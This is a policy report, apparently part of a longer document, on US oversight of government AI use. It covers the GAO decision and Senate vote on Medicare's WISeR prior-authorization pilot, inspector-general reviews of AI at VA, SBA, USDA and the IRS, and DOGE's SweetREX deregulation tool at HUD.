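For the third exception, GAO relied on *National Association of Home Health Agencies v. Schweiker*, a 1982 D.C. Circuit decision. Some home health agencies had been able to send their Medicare claims either to the health secretary or to a private intermediary, until the secretary required them to use intermediaries. The court held that this substantially affected the agencies' rights because they could no longer deal directly with the secretary. In a later case, the same court explained that the crucial element was who had the authority to decide.

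GAO found that WISeR made a similar change and "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies. It said the change could affect which claims Medicare pays, since the companies use new technology and earn money by reducing payments. HHS's point about voluntary participation applied only to the companies. Doctors and hospitals had to either request approval beforehand or face a review afterward.

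WISeR transferred decisions from one set of private companies to another. The new companies differ from the old ones mainly in their methods and in what they stand to gain. Medicare's own officials were not deciding individual claims before WISeR, and CMS can still set the rules, audit the companies and end their agreements.

GAO did not decide whether the companies were wrongly refusing treatment. It noted that the effects of WISeR were still unclear and that CMS had taken steps to reduce errors, such as using clinicians. Because agencies must submit a rule before it takes effect, GAO only needed to find that WISeR could change the outcome of claims.

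GAO also did not decide whether CMS could lawfully give these decisions to the companies. CMS relies on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets it test new ways of paying for care and waive certain legal requirements during the tests. It has waived provisions that might be read as restricting who can carry out prior authorization. A company's opponents could still argue that the law doesn't let CMS delegate this much, as telephone companies argued when the FCC left its decisions to the states. Only a court could settle that question. GAO had no power to stop the program, which continued.

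### Congress's attempts to end the pilot

The decision gave senators a way to force a vote. It appeared in the Senate's proceedings in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 14. Under Senate practice, publication there can start the review period for a rule the agency never submitted. Democrats introduced a resolution to overturn WISeR on May 20, according to Digital Health Insights' *WISeR under fire in Congress amid reports of delays in Washington state* (2026).

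On July 16, the Senate rejected the motion to take up the resolution by 50 votes to 46, with senators split along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). If the Senate had passed the resolution, it would still have needed approval from the House and the signature of the president, whose administration had launched WISeR.

If HHS had submitted the notice in July 2025, Congress could have voted before any patient needed the companies' approval. The Republican majority might well have supported WISeR then too, but senators would have been voting on a plan, not on whether to shut down a working program, as they were a year later.

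Some House Republicans were less supportive. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee voted in June 2026 to block the pilot. The committee's spending bill would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in Original Medicare, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson).

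Unlike a resolution of disapproval, a funding ban doesn't depend on whether an agency's notice counts as a rule, and legislators can attach it to a budget bill that the president is reluctant to veto. But Congress often fails to pass full budgets on time. The committee's bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running.

That law expires on December 11, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend temporary funding to March 19, 2027. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported the same day, in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers*, that Congress was trying to pass a government funding bill that week with a $20 billion health package attached. It was unclear whether the final bill would restrict WISeR. An extension on the existing terms would leave that decision to the new Congress,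 in which Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

### Delays and refusals in the first months

Legislators had little official data when they voted. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), House members complained that CMS had not released comprehensive figures on WISeR and that this prevented Congress from overseeing it properly. They asked for answers by July 15, the day before the Senate vote.

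Much of the detailed evidence came later, through a lawsuit. EFF had asked CMS for its agreements with the companies, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. According to Courthouse News, EFF complained that CMS missed two deadlines to respond. In March 2026 EFF sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that EFF published on September 8, almost eight weeks after the Senate vote, and more records followed in October.

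The records show that companies often missed the 72-hour deadline in the first months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In March, doctors' offices in Ohio complained on a feedback form that patients were in pain while they waited, and one office described cases that had been pending for more than six weeks. Doctors with complaints are more likely to fill in such a form, so their comments can't show how common long waits were. The contractors' weekly status reports are better evidence of that, because they cover requests whether or not anyone complained.

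EFF reports that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the company for Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS had picked treatments that it suspected doctors of overusing, and a company may refuse a request over a missing document and approve it a week later.

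About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS had decided against a delay, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the full version was ready. Automatic approval would have spared patients wrongful refusals but left Medicare with no check on waste. The low approval rate in Washington and the plan for automatic approvals in Ohio suggest that a patient's chance of approval could depend heavily on which company reviewed requests in her state.

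Hanson describes an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and that they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released the results in a report on WISeR. The sample is small and limited to one state, the hospitals all earn money from the procedures, and the survey doesn't track what happened to the patients. Still, Virtix's late decisions are consistent with the hospitals' account.

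Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found significant declines in the use of the selected services soon after the pilot began, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The declines could mean that WISeR is preventing waste, as CMS intends, or that patients are going without treatment they need, as critics fear. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether patients ended up in more pain, took more medication or went to the hospital more often. CMS says it may monitor such outcomes, including new prescriptions for pain medicine and emergency visits.

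The main gap in the evidence concerns the AI itself. The released records that EFF lists include company applications, signed agreements and a guide to how CMS audits the companies, but no results from tests of the software's accuracy. Outsiders can therefore see that decisions were late and many requests were refused, but not how often the software recommended a refusal or how often a clinician disagreed with it.

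### CMS's warnings and the companies' replies

CMS noticed some of the problems quickly. Between early February and mid-March 2026, it wrote to four of the six companies, but not to Cohere Health in Texas or Humata Health in Oklahoma. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October, and Hanson describes their contents.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
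| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working after an extension to February 5 | No written reply in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined late, that the faults were technical and that it met deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its refusals raised questions about whether it was following CMS's guidance | No written reply in the released records |

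CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer, a written account of how it would fix the problem, and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed the deadlines. It is unclear whether CMS ever withheld any. CMS later ordered a plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Parker Poe, calls the Virtix order an early test of the agency's ability to oversee these companies.

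The letters are good evidence that CMS kept some control over the companies. Michigan's unemployment agency let its software make fraud findings for almost two years, whereas CMS challenged Genzeon within six weeks of the launch. Zyter said its faults hadn't affected clinical review, and the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

But most of the complaints concerned missing letters, late decisions and a broken portal, which CMS could spot without reopening any patient's file. CMS questioned the refusals themselves only in its letter to Virtix. It also kept its warnings private, so legislators and patients could not learn of them from its public statements. When news of the order to Virtix came out, Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called it the agency's first acknowledgment of WISeR's failures, though CMS had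 by then been raising problems with the companies for months.

Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal health officials still argue that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. A faster, better-run WISeR might still achieve this. Its early technical failures are mostly fixable, but better portals and decision letters wouldn't change what a company earns from a wrongful refusal that nobody contests.

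### Adding regions and services

CMS reserved the right to add companies, regions and services in later years. Its two examples of what might influence that choice were the number of applicants and the identification of new services, neither of which measures how accurately the companies decide.

EFF reports that an internal planning document from June 2025 lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Some of the possible additions would require companies to make urgent decisions. CMS has not committed to including any of them, and its published criteria for the first year favored treatments that could safely wait. If companies took on urgent cases, an 83-day delay could be fatal, and even 72 hours might be too long. The list also includes medication without publicly available coverage criteria. Without those criteria, it would be harder for a doctor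 to know what evidence to send or for an auditor to say whether a refusal was wrong.

CMS is also considering a policy called gold carding, which would reduce the companies' role. It would exempt doctors and other providers from review once at least 90% of their requests had been approved, and withdraw the exemption if their claims stopped meeting Medicare's rules. This would save time for doctors with good records and let reviewers concentrate on the rest. But a company that wrongly refuses too many requests could keep careful doctors below the threshold.

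By law, CMS must commission an independent evaluation before expanding the model beyond a test, and it will use the findings on cost and quality of care to judge whether the model qualifies. CMS may be able to add a few services or states to the pilot without waiting for that evaluation. But if it announces the additions in another public notice, GAO's reasoning suggests that it would have to send the notice to Congress before the change takes effect, which would give legislators a chance to vote before the program applies to more patients.

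## Veterans Affairs and other US agencies: inspector-general reviews of AI use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, lets staff enter patients' health information into two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Some clinicians use the chatbots to draft medical notes. In 2026 the department's inspector general found that VA had not given them the safeguards it applied to another AI tool with a similar purpose.

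Inspectors general also reviewed AI at the Agriculture Department, the Small Business Administration and the Internal Revenue Service that year. They found systems without formal authorization, undocumented tests and a fraud-detection project missing from a public inventory. The agencies agreed to fix nearly all of these problems, but none of them stopped a system because of the reviews.

### The powers of a federal inspector general

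The Inspector General Act of 1978 created independent watchdog offices inside federal agencies. An inspector general can see almost any record the agency holds, interview its staff, inspect its facilities and subpoena documents from contractors. Each office chooses most of its own topics and reports to Congress twice a year. The agency head generally can't block an audit. When an inspector general finds an especially serious problem, they report it to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days.

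These powers give inspectors general better access than many other overseers have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had to sue for Medicare's records on WISeR, and Australian officials withheld important emails from the Ombudsman.

The law keeps inspectors general out of running programs, partly so that they never have to audit their own decisions. That is why they can recommend changes but can't order an agency to switch off a system or compensate someone it has harmed. (City inspectors general, such as Chicago's, get their powers from local law.)

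Federal inspectors general have also become easier to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, without first giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general for Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Health and Human Services and the Small Business Administration. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals were unlawful. But she declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

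The ruling left the notice rule in force but showed that a president could break it without having to reinstate anyone. VA's new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Her office still published a critical report on AI, as did the inspector-general offices at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration. These reports are some evidence that the offices' staff could still work independently, although they can't show which subjects an office avoided. The offices also held agencies to the Trump administration's own AI rules, which may have made the reports safer to publish.

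Some offices have fewer people to do this work. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a staff reduced by a voluntary departure program and a hiring freeze. In the half-year it covers, TIGTA's auditors and evaluators issued 17 reports on every aspect of the tax system.

### Medical notes drafted by a chatbot

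VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began its review on October 14, 2025, and lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown. On January 15, 2026, before finishing the review, it published a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warning that the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI tools. (VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, the part of VA that provides health care.) The office also sent the memorandum to congressional committees that oversee VA or control its budget.

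VA OIG published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Investigators interviewed leaders in health care and information technology and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They also examined an application in which staff shared prompts, the instructions they give a chatbot.

Of the 135 prompts in the application, 79 were clinical: 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and six for other tasks. Staff had chosen which prompts to share, so these numbers show what clinicians wanted from the chatbots but not how often they used them, which VA had no way to measure. One of VA's online channels about AI had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but the count doesn't separate clinicians from other staff.

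A clinician might paste the transcript of a visit into a chatbot, ask for a note in the usual format, read the draft and copy it into the patient's record. The draft could include a symptom the patient never mentioned or leave out one she did mention. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes with an invention rate of 1.5%. Of those inventions, 44% were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If those rates applied to each sentence of a 30-sentence note, nearly one note in five would contain a major invention. The chatbots also omitted 3.5% of the sentences that held relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. Reviewers may find omissions harder to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

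The study didn't test VA's chatbots with VA's prompts, so their error rates could be higher or lower. VA OIG didn't test them either, and it didn't identify any patients they had harmed. It searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't tell which notes a chatbot had drafted. If a bad summary led to the wrong treatment, staff might have reported the treatment without knowing that the summary had caused it.

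VA clinicians were relying on tools that the department didn't control, but these tools took over less of the decision than systems whose outputs are binding. A VA clinician can rewrite or discard a draft and remains responsible for the patient. In Michigan, by contrast, the software issued fraud findings itself, and Medicare's contractors must follow the AI companies' decisions.

No official had decided which clinical tasks the chatbots could perform, tested them on those tasks or monitored the results. VA had only draft guidance on using VA GPT in clinical settings, along with tip sheets and training. A clinician who corrects the errors she notices in her own notes can't tell whether a popular prompt tends to omit drug allergies from other clinicians' notes.

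### Memorandum M-25-21 and the high-impact label

VA OIG judged the department against the federal rules on AI in memorandum M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, issued the memorandum in April 2025. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI quickly and remove needless bureaucracy, while concentrating safeguards on high-impact uses.

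A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for instance on civil rights, access to government services or health. OMB's examples from health care include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. Because the label applies to a use, the same chatbot could be high-impact when it summarizes a patient's history but not when it drafts an agenda.

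Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply minimum practices to their high-impact uses. They must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an AI impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who use it
- provide human oversight and accountability
- offer remedies or appeals to the people affected
- consult users and the public

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, and the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilots also don't have to follow every practice if the officer certifies them. Otherwise, an agency is supposed to stop any high-impact use it can't bring into compliance.

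These requirements apply only if the agency itself decides that a use is high-impact. Otherwise, the minimum practices are optional and no waiver is needed. An official who wants to avoid the work therefore has a reason to deny that a use is high-impact rather than seek a waiver, which would require a written justification and leave some public record.

The IRS manual lets a senior AI adviser overrule officials who decide that a presumed high-impact use of AI is not one. It also calls for independent reviews of high-impact uses and waivers. The adviser still works for the IRS, but the people who want the system don't have the last word on its risks.

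Public inventories let outsiders compare how agencies use the "high-impact" label. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, VA listed 367 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, up from 227 a year earlier, and classed 215 of them as high-impact. That is 59%, compared with about one in eight across the federal government. Much of the gap may be because VA provides health care, but the department clearly wasn't avoiding the label everywhere.

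Other agencies rarely label their AI uses high-impact. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm counts more than 50 civilian uses connected with procurement or administration, including some in evaluating bids. Agencies had labeled one of the 50-plus uses high-impact. Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors, thinks agencies downgrade these uses for their own convenience.

### Why VA treated the chatbots as ordinary tools

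VA's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used them. One leader told investigators that the federal guidance was to limit bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of one part of M-25-21. A general-purpose tool has thousands of uses, and a department that had to assess each one might never release the tool. Staff who couldn't get an approved chatbot might paste patients' details into a commercial one.

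After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only for support and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. If so, the department could argue that the chatbot's output isn't a principal basis for any of those decisions.

VA OIG rejected the comparison with a search engine. A search engine finds pages that other people have written, whereas a chatbot combines and rewrites material to produce something new. During the review, neither of VA's chatbots could search the web at all, so their knowledge was also out of date. (VA later reported that Copilot Chat could search.)

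The distinction affects how easily a user can catch mistakes. A doctor who finds a drug guideline through a search engine can read the guideline. To check a chatbot's summary of a patient's history, she has to read the history herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Caseworkers in the benefits experiment missed most of their chatbot's mistakes. Doctors know more about their patients than those caseworkers knew about the rules, but VA had no data on how many errors its doctors caught.

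The stronger objection was that VA treated a similar tool differently. The department is piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the minimum practices, including testing before deployment. A clinician who pastes the transcript of a visit into VA GPT also gets a draft note to check. The safeguards depended on which program the clinician used, although a false statement in the record is equally dangerous in either case.

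VA could have removed this inconsistency by dropping the scribe's safeguards, arguing that a clinician reviews those notes too. But OMB's examples include diagnosis and treatment, which clinicians base on the record. A second doctor who reads the note months later will probably take it as her colleague's account of the visit.

The investigators themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. Colleagues had evaluated their prompts beforehand, and the team checked the output against the original material. VA OIG concluded that this use wasn't high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for its findings. So the office, too, classified its own use of AI, and readers have to trust its account of how much the team relied on the tool. But it disclosed the use and evaluated the prompts, which VA had not done for its clinicians.

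### What VA agreed to change

The January warning led to some changes within months. The leaders who introduced the chatbots hadn't coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety. The center's AI lead said there had been only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health. After the warning, VA's AI leaders gave the center a seat on a subcommittee that assesses AI. The center also began working with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the safety-reporting system that the agency shares with VA. The center had asked for such a category in 2025 but hadn't received a decision.

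In June VA OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VA's health system:

1. Define which clinical uses of the chatbots are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chatbots.
3. Make AI part of existing patient-safety monitoring, and train staff to report problems.

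The under secretary agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. VA promised guidance requiring performance assessments before deployment, continuing monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the warning and a year after OMB's deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI.

The recommendations didn't require VA to suspend clinical use in the meantime. The second recommendation is only for an evaluation, so VA could satisfy its wording without classifying the chatbots as high-impact. VA's plan goes further by committing the department to quality checks whenever staff use general-purpose chatbots in clinical work. If VA carries out the plan, patients could get most of the protection that a high-impact classification would have brought.

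### Fraud flags at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and other help, lent large sums during the pandemic. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir to pilot fraud detection in that lending. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes the inspector general's review of SBA's AI policies, made public that September.

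SBA had left the pilot out of its AI inventory. Its managers told the inspector general that it wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They may have reasoned that investigators only use a flag to decide where to look. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact.

Michigan's experience supports the inspector general's view because it shows that a fraud flag can do great harm if staff treat it as a finding. There is no evidence that SBA does this. But without the high-impact label, M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to test how often the model flags honest borrowers or to give them a remedy. In July, two months before the review came out, SBA announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

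The Small Business Administration (SBA) failed to publish the required AI inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. FedScoop reports that SBA had been using a machine-learning tool against pandemic loan fraud since at least 2021 and has since dropped it. The tool apparently never appeared in a public inventory.

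Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) said they had focused on networks, cloud computing and other infrastructure that better AI tools would need. The inspector general replied that those investments were more likely to succeed with proper governance. SBA agreed with all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included a better process for identifying high-impact uses of AI.

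### Missing approvals at the Agriculture Department

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses AI to spot supply-chain risks, estimate corn and soybean yields and make recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026). The department's inspector general looked at all 82 operational AI uses in USDA's 2024 inventory and published the results in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026).

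Seventy-three of the 82 AI uses had gone into operation without an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's decision to let a system run and accept the risks after reviewing its security controls. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked the required documents. An authorization gives a system a named official who has accepted responsibility for it, but it doesn't establish that a yield forecast is accurate or a permit recommendation fair.

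The inspector general also chose eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the department's assessments. The department had not performed or documented the reviews that OMB required. These cases show that the department wasn't reliably checking whether its AI uses were high-impact, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how many of the 82 are.

USDA had appointed a chief AI officer and published an AI strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory, as required. It had missed the deadlines for updating its policies, writing a generative AI policy and applying the minimum practices. USDA OIG attributed the missed deadlines to the department's decision to put adoption ahead of controls.

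It couldn't verify the inventory either, because USDA relies on yearly reports from the people in charge of each use. The department agreed to include an AI checklist in every technology purchase. That should catch new products, but not a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser.

### Undocumented tests at the tax agency

FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes a September 2026 TIGTA report on the data behind the IRS's high-impact AI. Of the five cases that TIGTA discusses, only one had any documentation of how staff had tested the data.

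IRS officials said that they had carried out the checks but hadn't made it a priority to document them. They may well have done so, but without documentation neither an auditor nor a successor could repeat the checks. The IRS agreed with TIGTA and said it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data. It also promised that by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses already running.

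Two other TIGTA reviews that year concerned how well the systems worked. In May it reported that a high percentage of the tax audits chosen by the IRS's current selection models had ended with no change to the tax owed. TIGTA suggested using audit results to improve the AI models that help choose cases, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. The IRS already has the kind of evidence that VA lacks. An audit that finds nothing to correct shows the IRS that it may have picked the wrong return, although it provides no information about the returns the IRS passed over. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes TIGTA's July finding that the data the IRS collected on its public chatbots was too unreliable to establish whether they were working.

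GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. The agency left 65 of them, more than half, out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. Secrecy can be justified, since knowing what triggers an audit could help people evade taxes. But for those 65 uses, outsiders depend on TIGTA, GAO and Congress to find out whether the safeguards exist.

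### Accepted recommendations and unfinished work

| Agency | Recommendations | Agency's response | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA | 3 | Agreed with two, and with one in principle | Due April 2027 |
| Agriculture | 4 | Agreed with all | One due in June 2026, one in September and two in December |
| Small Business Administration | 6 | Agreed with all | Open until the agency provides evidence |
| IRS (September review) | At least 2 | Agreed | Data procedures reported complete; impact assessments due November 2026 |

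VA, Agriculture and SBA agreed, fully or in principle, to all 13 recommendations from their inspectors general, but had completed none when the reports were published. Only the IRS said it had already carried out a recommendation. It is unclear whether Agriculture met its June and September target dates.

FedScoop reports that SBA had "resolved" all six recommendations, a term that can overstate progress. It means that the agency and its inspector general had agreed on what to do. The inspector general will close the recommendations only after seeing evidence that SBA has taken the agreed steps.

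The recommendations were easy to accept, which makes the high acceptance rate less impressive. Most asked an agency to write a policy, set up a process or comply with rules it already had to follow, and agencies could propose their own completion dates. An agency would probably resist harder if an inspector general told it to withdraw a tool that its staff liked.

The inspectors general did not ask VA, Agriculture or SBA to suspend any system, and none of their three reviews halted one. But persuading an agency to class a use as high-impact may have nearly the same effect as a suspension, because the agency must then meet the minimum practices, justify a waiver or stop the use. The dispute over SBA's fraud pilot therefore matters more than the agency's missing strategy documents.

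The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the agency that runs Medicare, is also under review. Its inspector general (HHS OIG) announced the *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on July 2 and plans to examine whether the department has set up AI governance that meets federal and departmental requirements. The stated objective covers governance across the department, so the audit may not reopen any of the refusals that AI companies have issued under WISeR.

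An audit of governance, like the completed reviews at VA and Agriculture, can establish whether an agency has the right policies and records without measuring how often its staff catch the AI's mistakes. VA would be a good place to measure that. An auditor could compare a sample of chatbot drafts with the visit transcripts behind them and the notes clinicians signed, and count the errors that remained in the signed notes. This would require VA to keep the transcripts and drafts and to mark which notes began with a chatbot.

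## US housing and consumer-finance regulators: AI-drafted rules and the contracts behind them

In mid-2025, staff of DOGE, the federal cost-cutting unit, introduced an AI tool called SweetREX at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool reviewed regulations, recommended which ones to repeal and drafted the legal documents to repeal them. HUD employees could accept a repeal without giving a reason, but to overrule the tool they had to explain in writing why a rule should stay.

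DOGE also claimed to have used the tool at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders and other financial companies. It is unclear whether either agency has repealed a rule because of the tool.

### How SweetREX worked

The SweetREX tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini model, and its creator was a third-year economics undergraduate, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions that the department released under the Freedom of Information Act, describes the process.

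1. The software collects a department's regulations and the statutes that authorize them. More than 8,000 words of instructions tell the model how to compare the two.
2. For each section of a regulation, the model answers yes or no to whether a statute requires it, and suggests deleting all, part or none of it. The answers fill a spreadsheet with one section per row.
3. Policy staff mark each row "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". They might exclude a section that another rulemaking already covers.
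4. Lawyers upload the spreadsheet and get back a marked-up regulation and two drafts. One is a proposed rule, which the public can comment on. The other is a direct final rule, which skips that stage and takes effect unless someone raises a significant objection.
5. After the comment period, the software groups similar comments together. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it within minutes.

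DOGE planned to add the last step in August and September 2025, so HUD's staff may never have used it. According to the slides, lawyers would spend 30 hours on each section without AI and 1.2 hours with it. The 1.2 hours include 12 minutes to analyze and answer more than 100,000 comments, compared with an estimated ten hours without AI. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect" because the work often took weeks, even on urgent rules.

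The model judged each section by nine criteria. DOGE based them on a presidential order about deregulation and on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges may not defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. Four of the criteria concern legality, such as whether a rule goes beyond its statute. Three others are policy judgments about whether a rule costs private parties more than it seems to be worth, holds back innovation or burdens small businesses. The model's answer still went into a column headed "Statutorily Required".

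Even the legal question, whether a statute required the rule, was too narrow. Suppose a statute tells a department to make sure subsidized homes are safe and leaves the details to its experts, who decide to require handrails on stairs. No statute requires the handrail rule, but Congress plainly authorized it. A reviewer who repealed rules because they were "not required" would be deleting rules that Congress had left to the department's judgment.

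The former Labor Department employee also doubted that a language model could make reasoned judgments about a ruling as broad as *Loper Bright*. Newer models may well do this better than those of mid-2025, but their output would still depend on the question DOGE asked.

### The cost of disagreeing

DOGE told reviewers that the proposed eliminations were "the default case". Its instructions asked for different amounts of work depending on the answer.

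| Reviewer's choice | Explanation requested |
|---|---|
| Accept a deletion | None |
| Accept the tool's advice to keep a section | None |
| Delete a section the tool would keep | About one sentence |
| Keep a section the tool would delete | Three or four sentences, ideally on why it is essential |

Reviewers who accepted a full deletion had almost nothing left to do on that row, but those who kept a section had to write the explanation and then go through the section again for parts to delete. DOGE's team would also go over the suggested changes with the program staff, sometimes with a lawyer present.

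A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a deletion is a mistake, and preventing it is worth *B* to her. If objecting takes *k* more effort than agreeing, she objects only when

*p* × *B* > *k*

If she had to write the same explanation whether she accepted or rejected the deletion, *k* would be close to zero, and even a modest doubt would be worth recording. Because deletion is the default, she doesn't object in doubtful cases, and the repeal goes forward without anyone having decided that it was right.

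The effort adds up. If the tool reviewed 1,083 sections, proposed deleting half of them, and staff wanted to keep a fifth of those, they would have about 108 explanations to write. At 15 minutes each, that is 27 hours of work, while accepting every deletion would take none of it. (Only the 1,083 comes from DOGE. The rest is invented.)

A cabinet secretary could give staff the same default without AI, and an elected government is entitled to tell its officials to look for rules to cut. But drafting hundreds of proposed repeals, each with its own rationale, used to take a lot of time, as did writing objections to them. With AI, the proposals take almost no time to draft, while the objections still take as long as before.

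The spreadsheet had columns where policy leads and lawyers recorded that they had finished their reviews. But the software ignored those columns, so it could draft a repeal whether or not anyone had signed off. Someone still had to upload the spreadsheet, and lawyers were supposed to edit the drafts before sending them to the White House office that reviews regulations.

HUD could have kept the tool and removed the imbalance by asking reviewers to explain every choice in a sentence. A blind second review of some accepted deletions would have shown how many mistakes they were letting through.

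### What became of the tool

The released documents show what DOGE proposed and how it told staff to respond, but most of what the public knows about actual use comes from a July 2025 Washington Post report based on a DOGE presentation and interviews with officials. According to CDO Magazine's (2025) summary, the plan was to analyze about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* adds that agencies were supposed to be able to finish their own lists in under four weeks.

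| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| DOGE told HUD staff to treat deletion as the default | The documents HUD released |
| HUD staff used the tool | Three employees who spoke to the Post |
| It made decisions on 1,083 HUD sections in under two weeks | DOGE's presentation, as reported |
| It wrote "100% of deregulations" at the CFPB | DOGE's presentation, as reported |
| Either agency repealed a rule because of it | None found |

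The two most striking figures come from people who were promoting the tool. The CFPB figure is also vague, because the software may have written repeals that officials had already decided on. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the Post also reported that the tool misread the law, but a few reported mistakes can't show how often it did so.

A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register can show whether HUD acted on SweetREX's advice. HUD didn't list the tool in its AI inventory or answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed SweetREX.

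The documents became public because Democracy Forward, a legal group, asked HUD for records in August 2025 and sued HUD and three other agencies that autumn. The four agencies responded in January with a joint court filing, OPM's *Answer* (2026), in which they acknowledged the group's requests but did not describe any AI tool. Where the group had cited press coverage, the agencies referred the judge to the articles.

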